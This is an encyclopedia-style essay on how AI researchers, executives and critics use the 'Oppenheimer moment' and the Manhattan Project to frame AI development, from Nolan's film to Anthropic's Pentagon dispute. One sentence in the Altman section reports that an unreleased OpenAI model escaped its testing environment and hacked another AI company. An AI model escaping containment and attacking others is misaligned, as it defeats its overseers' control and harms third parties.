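# AI's "Oppenheimer moment": Los Alamos as a self-image for AI researchers

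## Oppenheimer's story and how the 2023 film tied it to AI

An "Oppenheimer moment" is a point at which the makers of a powerful technology face responsibility for it. The phrase refers to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American physicist who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed and assembled the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since 2023, AI researchers, company heads, officials and critics have applied the phrase to the people building advanced artificial intelligence, and have compared them more broadly with the atomic scientists. They disagree about whether the lesson is that the builders should pause, that governments should step in, or that their own country should build it first.

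The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" owes much of its popularity to the film *Oppenheimer*, which Christopher Nolan wrote and directed. The film opened on 21 July 2023, eight months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. While promoting the film, Nolan told journalists that AI researchers were already using the phrase about themselves.

### From the German bomb to the security hearing

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and physicists soon saw that a chain reaction could release far more energy than any conventional explosive. Many of the physicists who later worked at Los Alamos had fled the Third Reich. Mecklin (2023) recounts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they knew Werner Heisenberg and other colleagues had stayed in Germany and worked on a bomb there. Fear of a German bomb was the original reason for the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme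 that ran from 1942 to 1946 with British and Canadian help. Los Alamos held its opening conference on bomb physics in March 1943 and had a test bomb ready twenty-eight months later, which an essayist in The New York Review of Books found astonishingly fast.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert, but most of the Los Alamos scientists kept working on the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team, had left at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up their own effort. He had joined to deter a German bomb and saw no reason to stay without one. He is the only Los Alamos scientist known to have resigned on grounds of conscience before Hiroshima.

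The organised dissent came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, in Chicago. The lab had finished most of its work by the spring of 1945, and its scientists had time to think about what would follow. In June a committee under the physicist James Franck sent the War Department the Franck Report, which was mostly about the years after the war. The committee argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any later agreement on control would need. It therefore proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. In July Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American programme by warning President Roosevelt in 1939, drew up a petition to President Truman. The seventy Met Lab scientists who signed it asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published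 the terms of surrender and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Army officials held the petition back, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before Hiroshima.

Oppenheimer sided with those who favored using the bomb. He sat with Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton on a panel that advised the government on its use. In June the four reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. Oppenheimer's laboratory also advised the officers who would deliver the bomb on detonation height, suitable weather and the kind of target that would most impress Japan's rulers.

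The historian Kai Bird, one of Oppenheimer's biographers, explained Oppenheimer's reasoning in PBS's *Kai Bird on the Triumph and Tragedy of Robert Oppenheimer* (2023). When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr arrived at Los Alamos at the end of 1943, he asked Oppenheimer whether the bomb would be big enough to end all wars. According to Bird, Oppenheimer persuaded himself that people would understand the weapon only if they saw it used in the Second World War, and that otherwise both sides would fight the next war with nuclear weapons. The argument is serious, but it was also convenient for Oppenheimer because his laboratory was about to finish the bomb.

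During the war, Oppenheimer did not do what people usually have in mind when they speak of an "Oppenheimer moment." Rotblat or the Chicago group would be better models of restraint, and an essayist in The Atlantic held up the Chicago scientists as the example for AI developers to follow.

Oppenheimer's efforts at restraint came afterwards. In early 1946 he was the leading scientist behind an American plan to put dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, under an international authority. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version at the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union would not accept it, and by the end of the year the plan had stalled. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Two months later, a committee of scientists that Oppenheimer chaired at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of US nuclear work, advised against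 a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful fusion weapon. Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Oppenheimer later dropped his opposition when he saw a new design he found "technically sweet".

His opponents held this advice against him. In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy, and President Eisenhower cut off his access to secrets. Oppenheimer had moved in left-wing circles in California in the 1930s, but he always denied having joined the Communist Party, and little in the public record contradicts him. He contested the suspension, and after nineteen days of hearings in the spring of 1954 a security panel decided two to one that he was loyal but a security risk. In June the commission took away his clearance for good, which ended his work as a government adviser. In December 2022, fifty-five years after his death, the energy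 secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision and called the process flawed and unfair.

### What Kai Bird took from the hearing

Bird and the late Martin Sherwin told this story in *American Prometheus* (2005), a Pulitzer Prize-winning biography that Sherwin had researched for some twenty-five years. In the Greek myth, Zeus punishes Prometheus for stealing fire for mankind, and the book's argument about scientists and policy centres on Oppenheimer's own punishment. Bird and Sherwin hold that the spying charge was a pretext. In their account, Oppenheimer had become a threat to the defence establishment and the budgets of the armed services because the father of the atomic bomb was arguing in public against relying on such weapons. Other scientists took this as a warning and kept to their narrow specialities.

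Bird applied the argument to AI in a New York Times essay of July 2023, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *The tragedy of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He wrote that the real tragedy was the hearing's warning to every scientist who might have spoken up as a public intellectual. He argued that AI was about to change how people live and work, but the country was not having the informed discussion with AI's inventors that would help it regulate wisely. He wanted politicians to listen more to people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the physicists Kip Thorne and Michio Kaku. A few days later he said on PBS that Oppenheimer, if he were alive, would want society to understand the consequences of AI and to regulate it. Around the film's release he also backed a bill from Senator Ed Markey to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, as The Week reported in *Biographer who inspired 'Oppenheimer'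 backs bill banning use of AI*.

Two of the essay's points don't hold up well. Bird wrote that politicians silenced Oppenheimer and that a long and dangerous arms race was the result, but the race was well under way before anyone silenced him. The plan for international control had failed by the end of 1946, the Soviet Union had the bomb in 1949, and the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in 1952. Scientists in general didn't fall quiet either. In the late 1950s Linus Pauling collected thousands of their signatures against nuclear testing, and Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences on disarmament. The hearing probably did most to quiet scientists who advised the government from the inside and needed a clearance to do it.

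The choice of Altman is odder. In 1949 Oppenheimer advised against a weapon that powerful people in his government wanted, and he had no commercial stake in the decision. Altman may well be worth listening to, but for different reasons, since he runs a company that sells AI.

### What Nolan said, and when

Nolan adopted the biographers' portrait of Oppenheimer more than their politics. He told Mecklin that *American Prometheus* had given him a feeling of what it was like to be Oppenheimer, and that he saw the film in that feeling. He wrote the script in the first person, including the stage directions, so that the audience would see events as Oppenheimer saw them. Thorpe (2023), a sociologist who has also written a study of Oppenheimer, thinks American culture keeps returning to him because one man's life is a "human-scaled" way to talk about an overwhelming subject. The first-person approach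 also limits the film, which never clearly shows what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as a critic observes in NTI's *Risky Business*. An AI researcher who watches it spends three hours seeing events almost entirely from the inventor's point of view, with hardly any time given to the people who were bombed.

AI was not part of the film's promotion at first. Mecklin interviewed Nolan in mid-May 2023, and Nolan did not mention AI in the published conversation. He talked about growing up in England in the 1980s with the fear of nuclear war, and about the physicists' calculation that the Trinity test had a tiny chance of igniting the atmosphere. When Mecklin turned to current events, they discussed Russia's threats over Ukraine. Nolan said that by the end of his research, he was most frightened by hearing people discuss small battlefield nuclear weapons as an acceptable option.

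About three weeks before the film opened, Nolan had lunch with Christopher Grimes of the Financial Times, whose article Today in the Markets has reposted. Grimes mentioned that technology executives had publicly warned that AI posed a risk of extinction comparable to nuclear war. Nolan replied that AI experts had told him this was their own "Oppenheimer moment", and he called the film a cautionary tale. He said that Oppenheimer's proposals for arms control had met resistance from governments that feared losing sovereignty. AI clearly needed regulation, he said, but AI companies operate across borders in a way that makes them hard for any one nation to regulate.

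The version that spread comes from a panel after a preview screening in New York, which a photograph caption in CGTN's *Director Chris Nolan warns of AI reaching its 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2023) dates to 15 July. The panel included Bird, Thorne, the physicist Carlo Rovelli and Thom Mason, the director of today's Los Alamos laboratory. The moderator, the television journalist Chuck Todd, asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer as the understanding of quantum physics advanced, according to Geraghty, in *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*. Nolan, who had not been asked about AI, said he hoped so, and that when he talked to leading AI researchers "they literally refer to this" as their Oppenheimer moment. He said they were looking to history to ask what responsibilities scientists have when a new technology may have unintended consequences. Todd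 then asked whether people in Silicon Valley really understood the implications. Nolan answered that they say they do, and that this was at least helpful. Weiss's *Christopher Nolan*, a first-hand report of the evening, includes the exchange.

Nolan's own worry was about people who hide behind machines. Hollywood's writers were on strike and its actors had just joined them, with AI among the disputed issues, and he complained that executives talked about "the algorithm" to avoid responsibility for what it did. He found this terrifying when applied to AI, because AI systems would eventually enter defence and be in charge of nuclear weapons. If people could then treat the system as separate from whoever programmed it and put it to use, "we're doomed", he said, in remarks that Euronews took from Variety. Those who signed the extinction warnings that Grimes had raised feared, among other things,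 that the makers of an AI system could lose control of it, whereas Nolan feared that the makers would claim they could not control it.

Nolan and Bird made different points from the same stage. Bird hoped the film would start a conversation about the need for scientists as public intellectuals, so he was asking the public and its politicians to listen to scientists. Nolan wanted the inventors and users of the technology to answer for what they do with it.

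Nolan repeated the claim about researchers in August on NPR's *Fresh Air*, in the interview behind Michigan Public's *'Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world'*. This time he referred to "a lot of the researchers in AI" rather than the "leading researchers" he had mentioned in July. In November he collected an award in Washington from the Federation of American Scientists (2023), which scientists founded in 1945 in response to the bomb, and sparred briefly on stage with Senator Todd Young about regulating AI. The next day Ross Andersen of The Atlantic asked him why he had never made a film about AI. Nolan replied that his brother's television series had covered the subject and that Stanley Kubrick's *2001* had more or less said everything (Andersen, 2023, *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology*). He did not mention the researchers, and he described his films as stories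 without a specific message for society.

In these interviews Nolan did not name the researchers or say how many there were. They were speaking privately to a man who had just made a film about Oppenheimer, which strongly suggested the comparison. There is no reason to doubt that several of them made it, but his remarks are evidence that some AI researchers talked this way in the summer of 2023, not that the field as a whole did. Headlines left out these limits. Geraghty's has Nolan himself warning that AI is reaching such a moment, though he had reported what others told him. Three years later, *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) still presented the line as what AI researchers say.

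### Three meanings of the phrase

If Nolan reported them correctly, the researchers used "Oppenheimer moment" to mean a personal reckoning, in which a scientist stops and asks what he or she owes the people the work will affect. That is still the most common use of the phrase. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a December 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, draws from the Manhattan Project the lesson that scientists have real influence and a moral and political responsibility to match. Such a reckoning can come too late to change anything. Rotblat's came in time for him to leave the project, while Oppenheimer's, as far as anyone can tell, came mostly after Hiroshima.

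Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies, defines an "Oppenheimer moment" as the point at which high officials decide to release a "potentially cataclysmic" technology without being able to predict the consequences and without first imposing strict safeguards (*Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment*, 2025). His model is the summer of 1945, when Germany was no longer a reason to build the bomb and many atomic scientists opposed using it on Japan, but the leaders of Los Alamos pressed on. He applies the term to President Trump, who rescinded the previous administration's order on AI safety in January 2025 and published a plan to speed up AI development that July.

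In Klare's account, nobody needs to feel responsible. The moment is the decision to go ahead, made by whoever has the power to do so. That makes Trump a better candidate than any researcher, and Oppenheimer an awkward one, since he advised on the use of the bomb but Truman and his ministers made the decision. Klare's history also fits poorly with his definition. He writes that Oppenheimer and his colleagues knew they were about to cause mass death and push other countries to seek the bomb, so they were hardly ignorant of the consequences. His case is stronger on the missing safeguards.

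Politicians tend to use "Oppenheimer moment" in another sense, to mean a limited time in which to regulate AI. Markey argued in Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* that officials ignored Oppenheimer's calls for international cooperation on nuclear technology, and that the country must not repeat the mistake with AI. Bird's remarks on PBS fit this sense, as does the second half of Nolan's lunch with Grimes, where he moved within a few sentences from what scientists owe to what governments should do. On this reading, the date that matters is 1946, rather than that of Trinity or the hearing, because negotiations at the United Nations failed that year even though the United States was still the only country with the bomb.

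## How AI researchers and company heads see themselves in the atomic scientists

Nolan did not name the researchers he mentioned, but several of the best-known people in AI have publicly compared themselves or their companies with the atomic scientists. Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman did so years before the film. Hinton used the comparison to explain why he did work he thought might be dangerous. Altman at first used it to convey the scale of what he wanted to build.

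### Hinton and the "technically sweet" sentence

Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. When people asked how he could work on something so risky, he used to answer with a line from Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." Oppenheimer was explaining why his committee, which had objected to the hydrogen bomb in 1949, no longer objected in 1951, after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work. He told the panel that people debate what to do with such a thing only after it has been shown to work, and that it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

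The context makes the sentence more damning. In 1949 Oppenheimer and most of his committee objected to the hydrogen bomb on moral as well as technical grounds, warning that it might become a weapon of genocide. The new design resolved only the technical objection, so Oppenheimer was in effect telling the panel that an elegant solution had made the moral objection go away without anyone answering it. A scientist who borrows the line to explain his own work is making a similar admission, whether he means to or not.

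Hinton came close to comparing himself to the atomic scientists in an exchange with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which The New Yorker printed in November 2015 and the blog New Savanna (2015) quotes. Hinton didn't expect AI before 2070, and he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The magazine's reporter, not Hinton, noticed the echo of Oppenheimer and quoted him. Hinton thought the danger was more than half a century away, which made his motive fairly easy to admit.

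Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton had once believed general AI was decades off but by then expected it sooner, and that he put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. The New York Times reported when he left that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line but had stopped. He told the paper that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

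The excuse that "somebody else would have" done the work is probably true of neural networks, since several groups were working on them by the time they began to succeed. Unlike "technically sweet," which describes what the scientist wants, this excuse depends on what other people were about to do. Scientists can be wrong about that, and the physicists who raced Germany to the bomb were.

Hinton has since been careful about how much guilt he accepts. After winning the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, he distinguished the regret of someone who did what he knew to be wrong from the regret of someone who would do the same again but fears how it will turn out. He claimed only the second kind, and by his own account his work was reasonable given what he knew at the time. In a University of Edinburgh interview, he said his public warnings were meant to make people understand that the existential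 threat was real, even if it was longer-term. The press tends to portray him as more tormented. After the prize, Fortune (2024) called him "both Prometheus and Cassandra" and compared him to Oppenheimer as a scientist torn between the wish to achieve and the duty to reflect.

### Altman, from recruitment to "what have we done?"

In May 2015 Altman, who was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could get many of the top fifty people in the field to join, and suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the staff earned start-up pay. Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI that December. The email became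 public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

The phrase was a recruiting pitch, but it also implied the same reasoning as in 1939, when Szilard urged Roosevelt to act because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In Altman's version, Google took Germany's place. The fear of a Nazi bomb was a much better reason to hurry than the fear that a rival company would get ahead.

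Altman returned to the comparison over dinner with a New York Times reporter in 2019, in a conversation the paper published in March 2023. He called the wartime effort a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to," according to Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* (2023). OpenAI then had roughly a hundred employees. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and cost $2 billion, almost 1 per cent of a year's national output, according to Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023).

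At the same dinner Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that "technology happens because it is possible." Oppenheimer's remark, as usually quoted, is that people find the deep things in science because it was possible to find them, not because they are useful. Altman applied this idea about discovery to engineering, where it fits less well, because a bomb or a large AI model, unlike a fact about nature, exists only if someone decides to pay for it.

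When *Oppenheimer* came out in July 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that he had hoped it would inspire a generation of children to become physicists, but it "really missed the mark on that". He wanted someone to make a film that would, and thought *The Social Network* had done this for start-up founders. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher then at OpenAI, thought the film was good but had hoped for a true-story "Avengers of Science". Vice's *The People Building AI with ‘Existential Risk’ Are Really Not Getting ‘Oppenheimer’* found these reactions grotesque. *The Social Network* is about the emptiness of a founder's ambition, and two months earlier Altman had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The article concluded that people who claim to be building a new atom bomb should worry everyone when they "only see the great, and none of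 the terrible."

Vice had a point about Altman, who had publicly named extinction as a risk and might have been expected to notice what the film was about, though a short post about a film is thin evidence of what a person sees. Vice also argued that ChatGPT is a "word calculator" and that its makers gain when the public and investors think of it as something like the bomb. The point about who gains is fair, and it applies to every company head in this section. The "word calculator" description is harder to defend now that OpenAI has disclosed, in July 2026, that an unreleased model escaped its testing environment and hacked another AI company (ChinaTechNews, *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us*, 2026).

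By 2025 Altman was drawing on a later part of the Los Alamos story. He said on the comedian Theo Von's podcast that there are moments in the history of science when a group of scientists look at their creation and ask "what have we done?" Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project* takes him to mean that OpenAI's researchers sometimes feel the same moral weight as witnesses of the first nuclear test. But in the same conversation he offered the transistor as "a less dramatic example" of a technology whose effects nobody could foresee, and hardly anyone thinks its inventors bear much blame for them.

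Altman's tone moved from ambition to unease, but his 2015 email already assumed that AI was dangerous enough for it to matter who built it. In 2015 and 2019 he was trying to assemble a team and raise money, and he used the Manhattan Project as an example of organisation. In 2025 he was talking to a general audience that already used his product, and he cited the scientists' doubts instead. A former adviser told The New York Times that in a single conversation Altman "is both sides of the debate club".

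### Anthropic's reading of the atomic bomb

Reporters have most often found the comparison among ordinary employees at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Kevin Roose of The New York Times spent several weeks interviewing people there in 2023. He wrote that some of them likened themselves to Oppenheimer and were reading *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's history. Willison (2023) quotes Roose as saying that "dread was a dominant theme" and that he felt like a food writer at a trendy restaurant whose kitchen staff only wanted to discuss food poisoning.

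The habit continued after the film. In August 2026 The Information described Rhodes's book as essential reading at Anthropic. The employees' book club had ordered a hundred copies, and Rhodes, now 89, travelled to San Francisco in late 2025 to speak to it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, counts the book among his favourites. He has said he identifies with Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and later fought to keep it under human control. Amodei puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" for civilisation at 25 per cent.

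Szilard helped start the American bomb programme and also opposed it, so he is a fitting choice for Amodei, who warns about AI and builds it. But the Army distrusted Szilard, and by 1945 he had no power over the bomb. Amodei decides what Anthropic trains and sells, which puts him closer to Oppenheimer, or even to General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project.

Rhodes does not share his readers' alarm. He told The Information that he was struck by the "moral panic" over AI, a reaction he has seen with every new technology he has studied. Preachers in seventeenth-century England called coal the devil's excrement, and people also protested against the motor car. In his view, people slowly develop laws and customs around a technology until it becomes "a human artifact". He is writing a comic novel in which robots take over the world and the surviving children outwit them.

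This argument is odd coming from a historian of the atomic bomb, because the bomb is the obvious exception to his pattern. Nobody would say that the physicists who feared it in 1945 were in a moral panic. Rhodes's pattern also depends on having time to develop controls slowly, and Anthropic's staff fear that there won't be enough time. Still, his view shows that someone can know the history of the Manhattan Project as well as anyone alive and not see it repeating in AI.

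Other readers have drawn mixed conclusions. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wrote the Windows on Theory essay after reading Rhodes, thought AI was like the bomb in one respect: an advance is impossible at first, then hugely expensive, and later more or less inevitable. He therefore doubted that pauses would make much long-term difference, which is close to Altman's premise of 2015, but thought the decisions of whoever makes the advance first could matter a great deal. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast saw a stronger likeness, and introduced both projects in the interview *Richard Rhodes* as potentially apocalyptic technology in "an uncertain arms-race situation".

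This evidence shows that the comparison has been part of Anthropic's culture for at least three years and that its chief executive encourages it by example. It doesn't show that most of the staff, let alone most AI researchers, see themselves in the atomic scientists. Roose wrote of some employees, and a hundred copies of a book can reach many readers, but people read about the Manhattan Project for many reasons besides thinking they are in a similar one. Reporters are also more likely to remember an employee who mentions Oppenheimer than one who talks about code.

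Some outsiders suspect that AI's builders liken themselves to grander figures than the atomic scientists. Newport, a computer scientist and critic of the AI companies, wrote in September 2026 that in some sense "they see themselves as prophets" who will usher in a Messianic age. The same person could see himself both ways, but someone who thinks he is Oppenheimer at least believes he has a decision to make, while a prophet expects the new age to come whatever he does.

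### Nielsen's audience and Hassabis's answer

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen raised that decision directly with AI workers. In August 2023 an organiser asked him to speak before a private screening of *Oppenheimer* because he had worked on AI and, in the late 1990s, at Los Alamos, though not on weapons. *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023) begins with a party where he met a senior person from a well-known AI start-up, who volunteered that humanity had about a 50 per cent chance of extinction from AI. Nielsen asked why they worked there, and they replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

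Nielsen called this an unusually stark version of a conversation he had had several times. Others gave him reasons that sometimes seemed sincere and well thought out but too often seemed self-serving. He thought people who work on AI while fearing it are in much the same position as Manhattan Project participants, and he asked his audience to understand how those participants' moral thinking developed before judging them. He set aside the usual defences of the bomb, such as the lives it may have saved by ending the war, because most participants were not thinking of them when they joined.

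His advice differs from most talk of an "Oppenheimer moment" because he treats the atomic scientists as individuals who made different choices. He sketched four of them as models and recommended the memoir of Rotblat, who left Los Alamos. He did not tell the audience which one to copy, and admitted that he was uncomfortable with the request to connect the two projects and not yet sure what choices to recommend. The example of the person with the house and car is still a useful corrective, because nobody at Los Alamos got rich, and a comparison with Oppenheimer can make an ordinary financial motive look like a tragic dilemma.

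In 2025, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) reports that he argued for an international institution to govern AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a guide, without endorsing the parallel outright or dwelling on his own conscience. Oppenheimer also argued for an international institution in 1946, but only after his laboratory had finished its work. Hassabis did so while DeepMind was still competing to build the technology. His institution could therefore still come in time if governments agree to create one, though until then his proposal requires nothing of DeepMind.

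### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after about four months. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of text, images and code. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview carried by To Vima, that he did not want to take part in a rush to build systems that improve themselves. He had found Anthropic's safety work earnest, but he no longer believed any company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across many tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He had considered moving to safety research, but said that even this "felt like being complicit in the race".

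The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to reconsider their work. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a thread in which he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. These statements are better evidence than Nolan's of what researchers say among themselves, because they come from named insiders, one of whom still worked at Anthropic at the time. But they are evidence of fear, and researchers can fear AI without thinking of Oppenheimer.

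Journalists made the comparison to Oppenheimer. The ChinaTechNews article opens with him reciting "Now I am become Death" at the Trinity test and attributes the same "collision of authorship and horror" to Coxon. Twenty years after the test, Oppenheimer said only that the line had come to his mind, and his brother Frank, who was with him, remembered him saying only something like "it worked". The parallel is also loose because Oppenheimer stayed until the bomb was finished and used, whereas Coxon left partway through. Rotblat is a closer match, but he left because the race with Germany had turned out not to exist, while Coxon publicly left a race that was still speeding up.

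Altman had admired the Manhattan Project for its ambition, but to Coxon it was a more serious arrangement than today's AI work because a state had taken charge of it. Anthropic's staff discuss what their models can do in a channel on Slack, an office messaging service. Coxon thought it "kind of insane" that this happened on the laptops of some engineers in San Francisco and not in "a bunker in the desert" like the Manhattan Project, though Los Alamos was actually a fenced town on a mesa.

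His post drew more than 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for a similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centres in the meantime, and warns that repetition can spread a claim whether or not it is true. An open letter that more than 1,100 employees signed in July 2026 is a better sign of opinion inside the companies. It asks the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist all signed it. The letter resembles Szilard's 1945 Chicago petition, which Oppenheimer opposed circulating at Los Alamos, except that this time people in charge signed.

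Critics of the comparison with the atomic scientists point out that AI researchers and company heads own shares in their companies. Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, asks whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. He finds it "obnoxious and unhelpful" that founders discover the peril after becoming billionaires, and he wants regulation. This is a little unfair to Amodei and Altman, who were warning about AI long before they were rich, but their comparison does leave out that Oppenheimer drew a salary and had nothing to sell.

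The venture capital firm a16z makes a similar joke for the opposite purpose. Its essay imagines Oppenheimer as an executive at "McBombalds", a private bomb-maker that gives the US government only conditional access. The company would hold a demonstration for Japanese observers in an uninhabited place, but it won't authorise every lawful military use, and it fits the bombs it ships with a switch that disarms them over cities. The target is Anthropic, which puts conditions on how the government may use its models. It is fair to ask why a company should hold a veto over an elected government. But the Franck committee did propose a demonstration in an uninhabited place in June 1945, and Szilard's petition also asked the government to accept conditions on using the bomb. The satire therefore works better against an Oppenheimer who runs a company than against the Chicago scientists, who wanted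 conditions even though they had no company.

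## Three proposals built on the comparison: AI weapons, a state AGI project and a treaty

The advice people draw from the history of the atomic bomb depends on which period they look to. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, looks to 1939, when physicists gave their first warnings, and wants American engineers to build AI weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, looks to 1940 and 1941, when physicists stopped publishing and the government took over. He expects the state to take charge of AGI, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Alexander Schallenberg wanted a treaty. As Austria's foreign minister, he warned that the time for limiting a new weapon was running out, which best fits the failed negotiations of 1946.

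### Karp and the letter of 1939

*Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023), published four days after the film opened, argued against slowing down AI. By then, more than 33,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. Karp granted that the signatories' worries were "not unjustified", since even the people who build the newest models could not explain why the models worked. But he thought America's adversaries would go ahead whatever Americans decided, and would punish any hesitation. He took from the game theorist Thomas Schelling the idea that the power to hurt is bargaining power, so that a country needs weapons even to negotiate. He concluded that engineers who are happy to optimise advertisements should also be willing to write software for the Marines.

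He did ask for guardrails on the ability of AI programs to connect by themselves to power grids, air traffic control, and defence and intelligence networks, so that the machine stays subordinate to its maker. A year later, according to Fortune (2024), he said the United States would very likely face a three-front war with China, Russia and Iran, and that the Pentagon should keep developing autonomous weapons at full speed. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because an autonomous weapon places software deep inside a defence system and lets it select and attack targets without further human action.

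At the end of the essay, Karp recalls the letter that Albert Einstein sent to Roosevelt in 1939, which Szilard helped write. Einstein asked for permanent contact between the administration and the physicists, and for quick action if necessary. Karp wants the same closeness between the state and Silicon Valley. The letter supports him on one point, since the scientists did go to the government early and unasked. But Szilard was worried about a particular rival, Germany, which had given up its bomb project by the time Rotblat left Los Alamos. Karp doesn't say how engineers would find out that their adversaries had slowed down, or what they should do then. He also leaves out Szilard's Chicago petition of 1945.

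Karp is open about Palantir's interest. The company sells software for choosing targets and planning missions, and he considers its interests "fundamentally aligned" with the country's. Fortune (2023) called him the latest of many to compare AI with nuclear weapons, but few of the others had such a direct commercial reason to do so. He may be right about China or Russia, but because of that interest, his word alone is poor evidence that an arms race has begun.

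His book *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with his colleague Nicholas Zamiska, bases a proposal on the complaint about engineers. The Free Press introduced an essay by Karp that year as a call for a new Manhattan Project, joining the government and the technology sector. The project proposed in the book aims to ensure that only the United States and its allies have the most advanced battlefield AI. The bomb is a poor precedent for this aim, since the American monopoly on it lasted only four years. A critic in Common Dreams rejects the aim itself, describing the project as a more efficient way to build killing machines for an "outmoded quest for global dominance".

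Karp has largely got the cooperation with the military that he wanted from engineers. He had complained about Google employees, who protested in 2018 before the company gave up a Pentagon contract, and about similar resistance at Microsoft in 2019. By early 2026 even Anthropic was supplying the military with AI for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and its dispute with the Pentagon that year was over two uses of its AI.

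### Truman's handkerchief and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Erik Torenberg wrote *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, the a16z essay about the imaginary bomb-maker McBombalds, in March 2026, in the middle of that quarrel. He begins with a scene from the film, based on a real meeting after the war, in which Oppenheimer tells President Truman that he has blood on his hands. Truman waves a handkerchief at him and says that the people of Hiroshima care about who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Torenberg (2026) is interested in a point neither man disputes, that the government will decide how to use the weapon.

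Torenberg then argues that if AI is comparable to a nuclear weapon, as Anthropic says, a private company already has such a weapon and is setting terms for an elected government. He thinks it is too late to ask whether anyone should build it, so the only choice left is whom to trust with its military use. He concedes that the government won't always be the best steward, but insists that anyone who objects to the government having this power must explain why someone else deserves it more.

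Anthropic asked for rather less than McBombalds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which he said had never been in the company's contracts. He called mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them, and he offered to work with the department on improving reliability.

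Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model "for all lawful purposes", and a $200 million contract was at stake. The dispute was therefore less about what the military planned to do than about who could rule it out. The White House said the next day, in a post reproduced by TechSpot, that the commander-in-chief, not a "radical left, woke company", should decide how the military fights.

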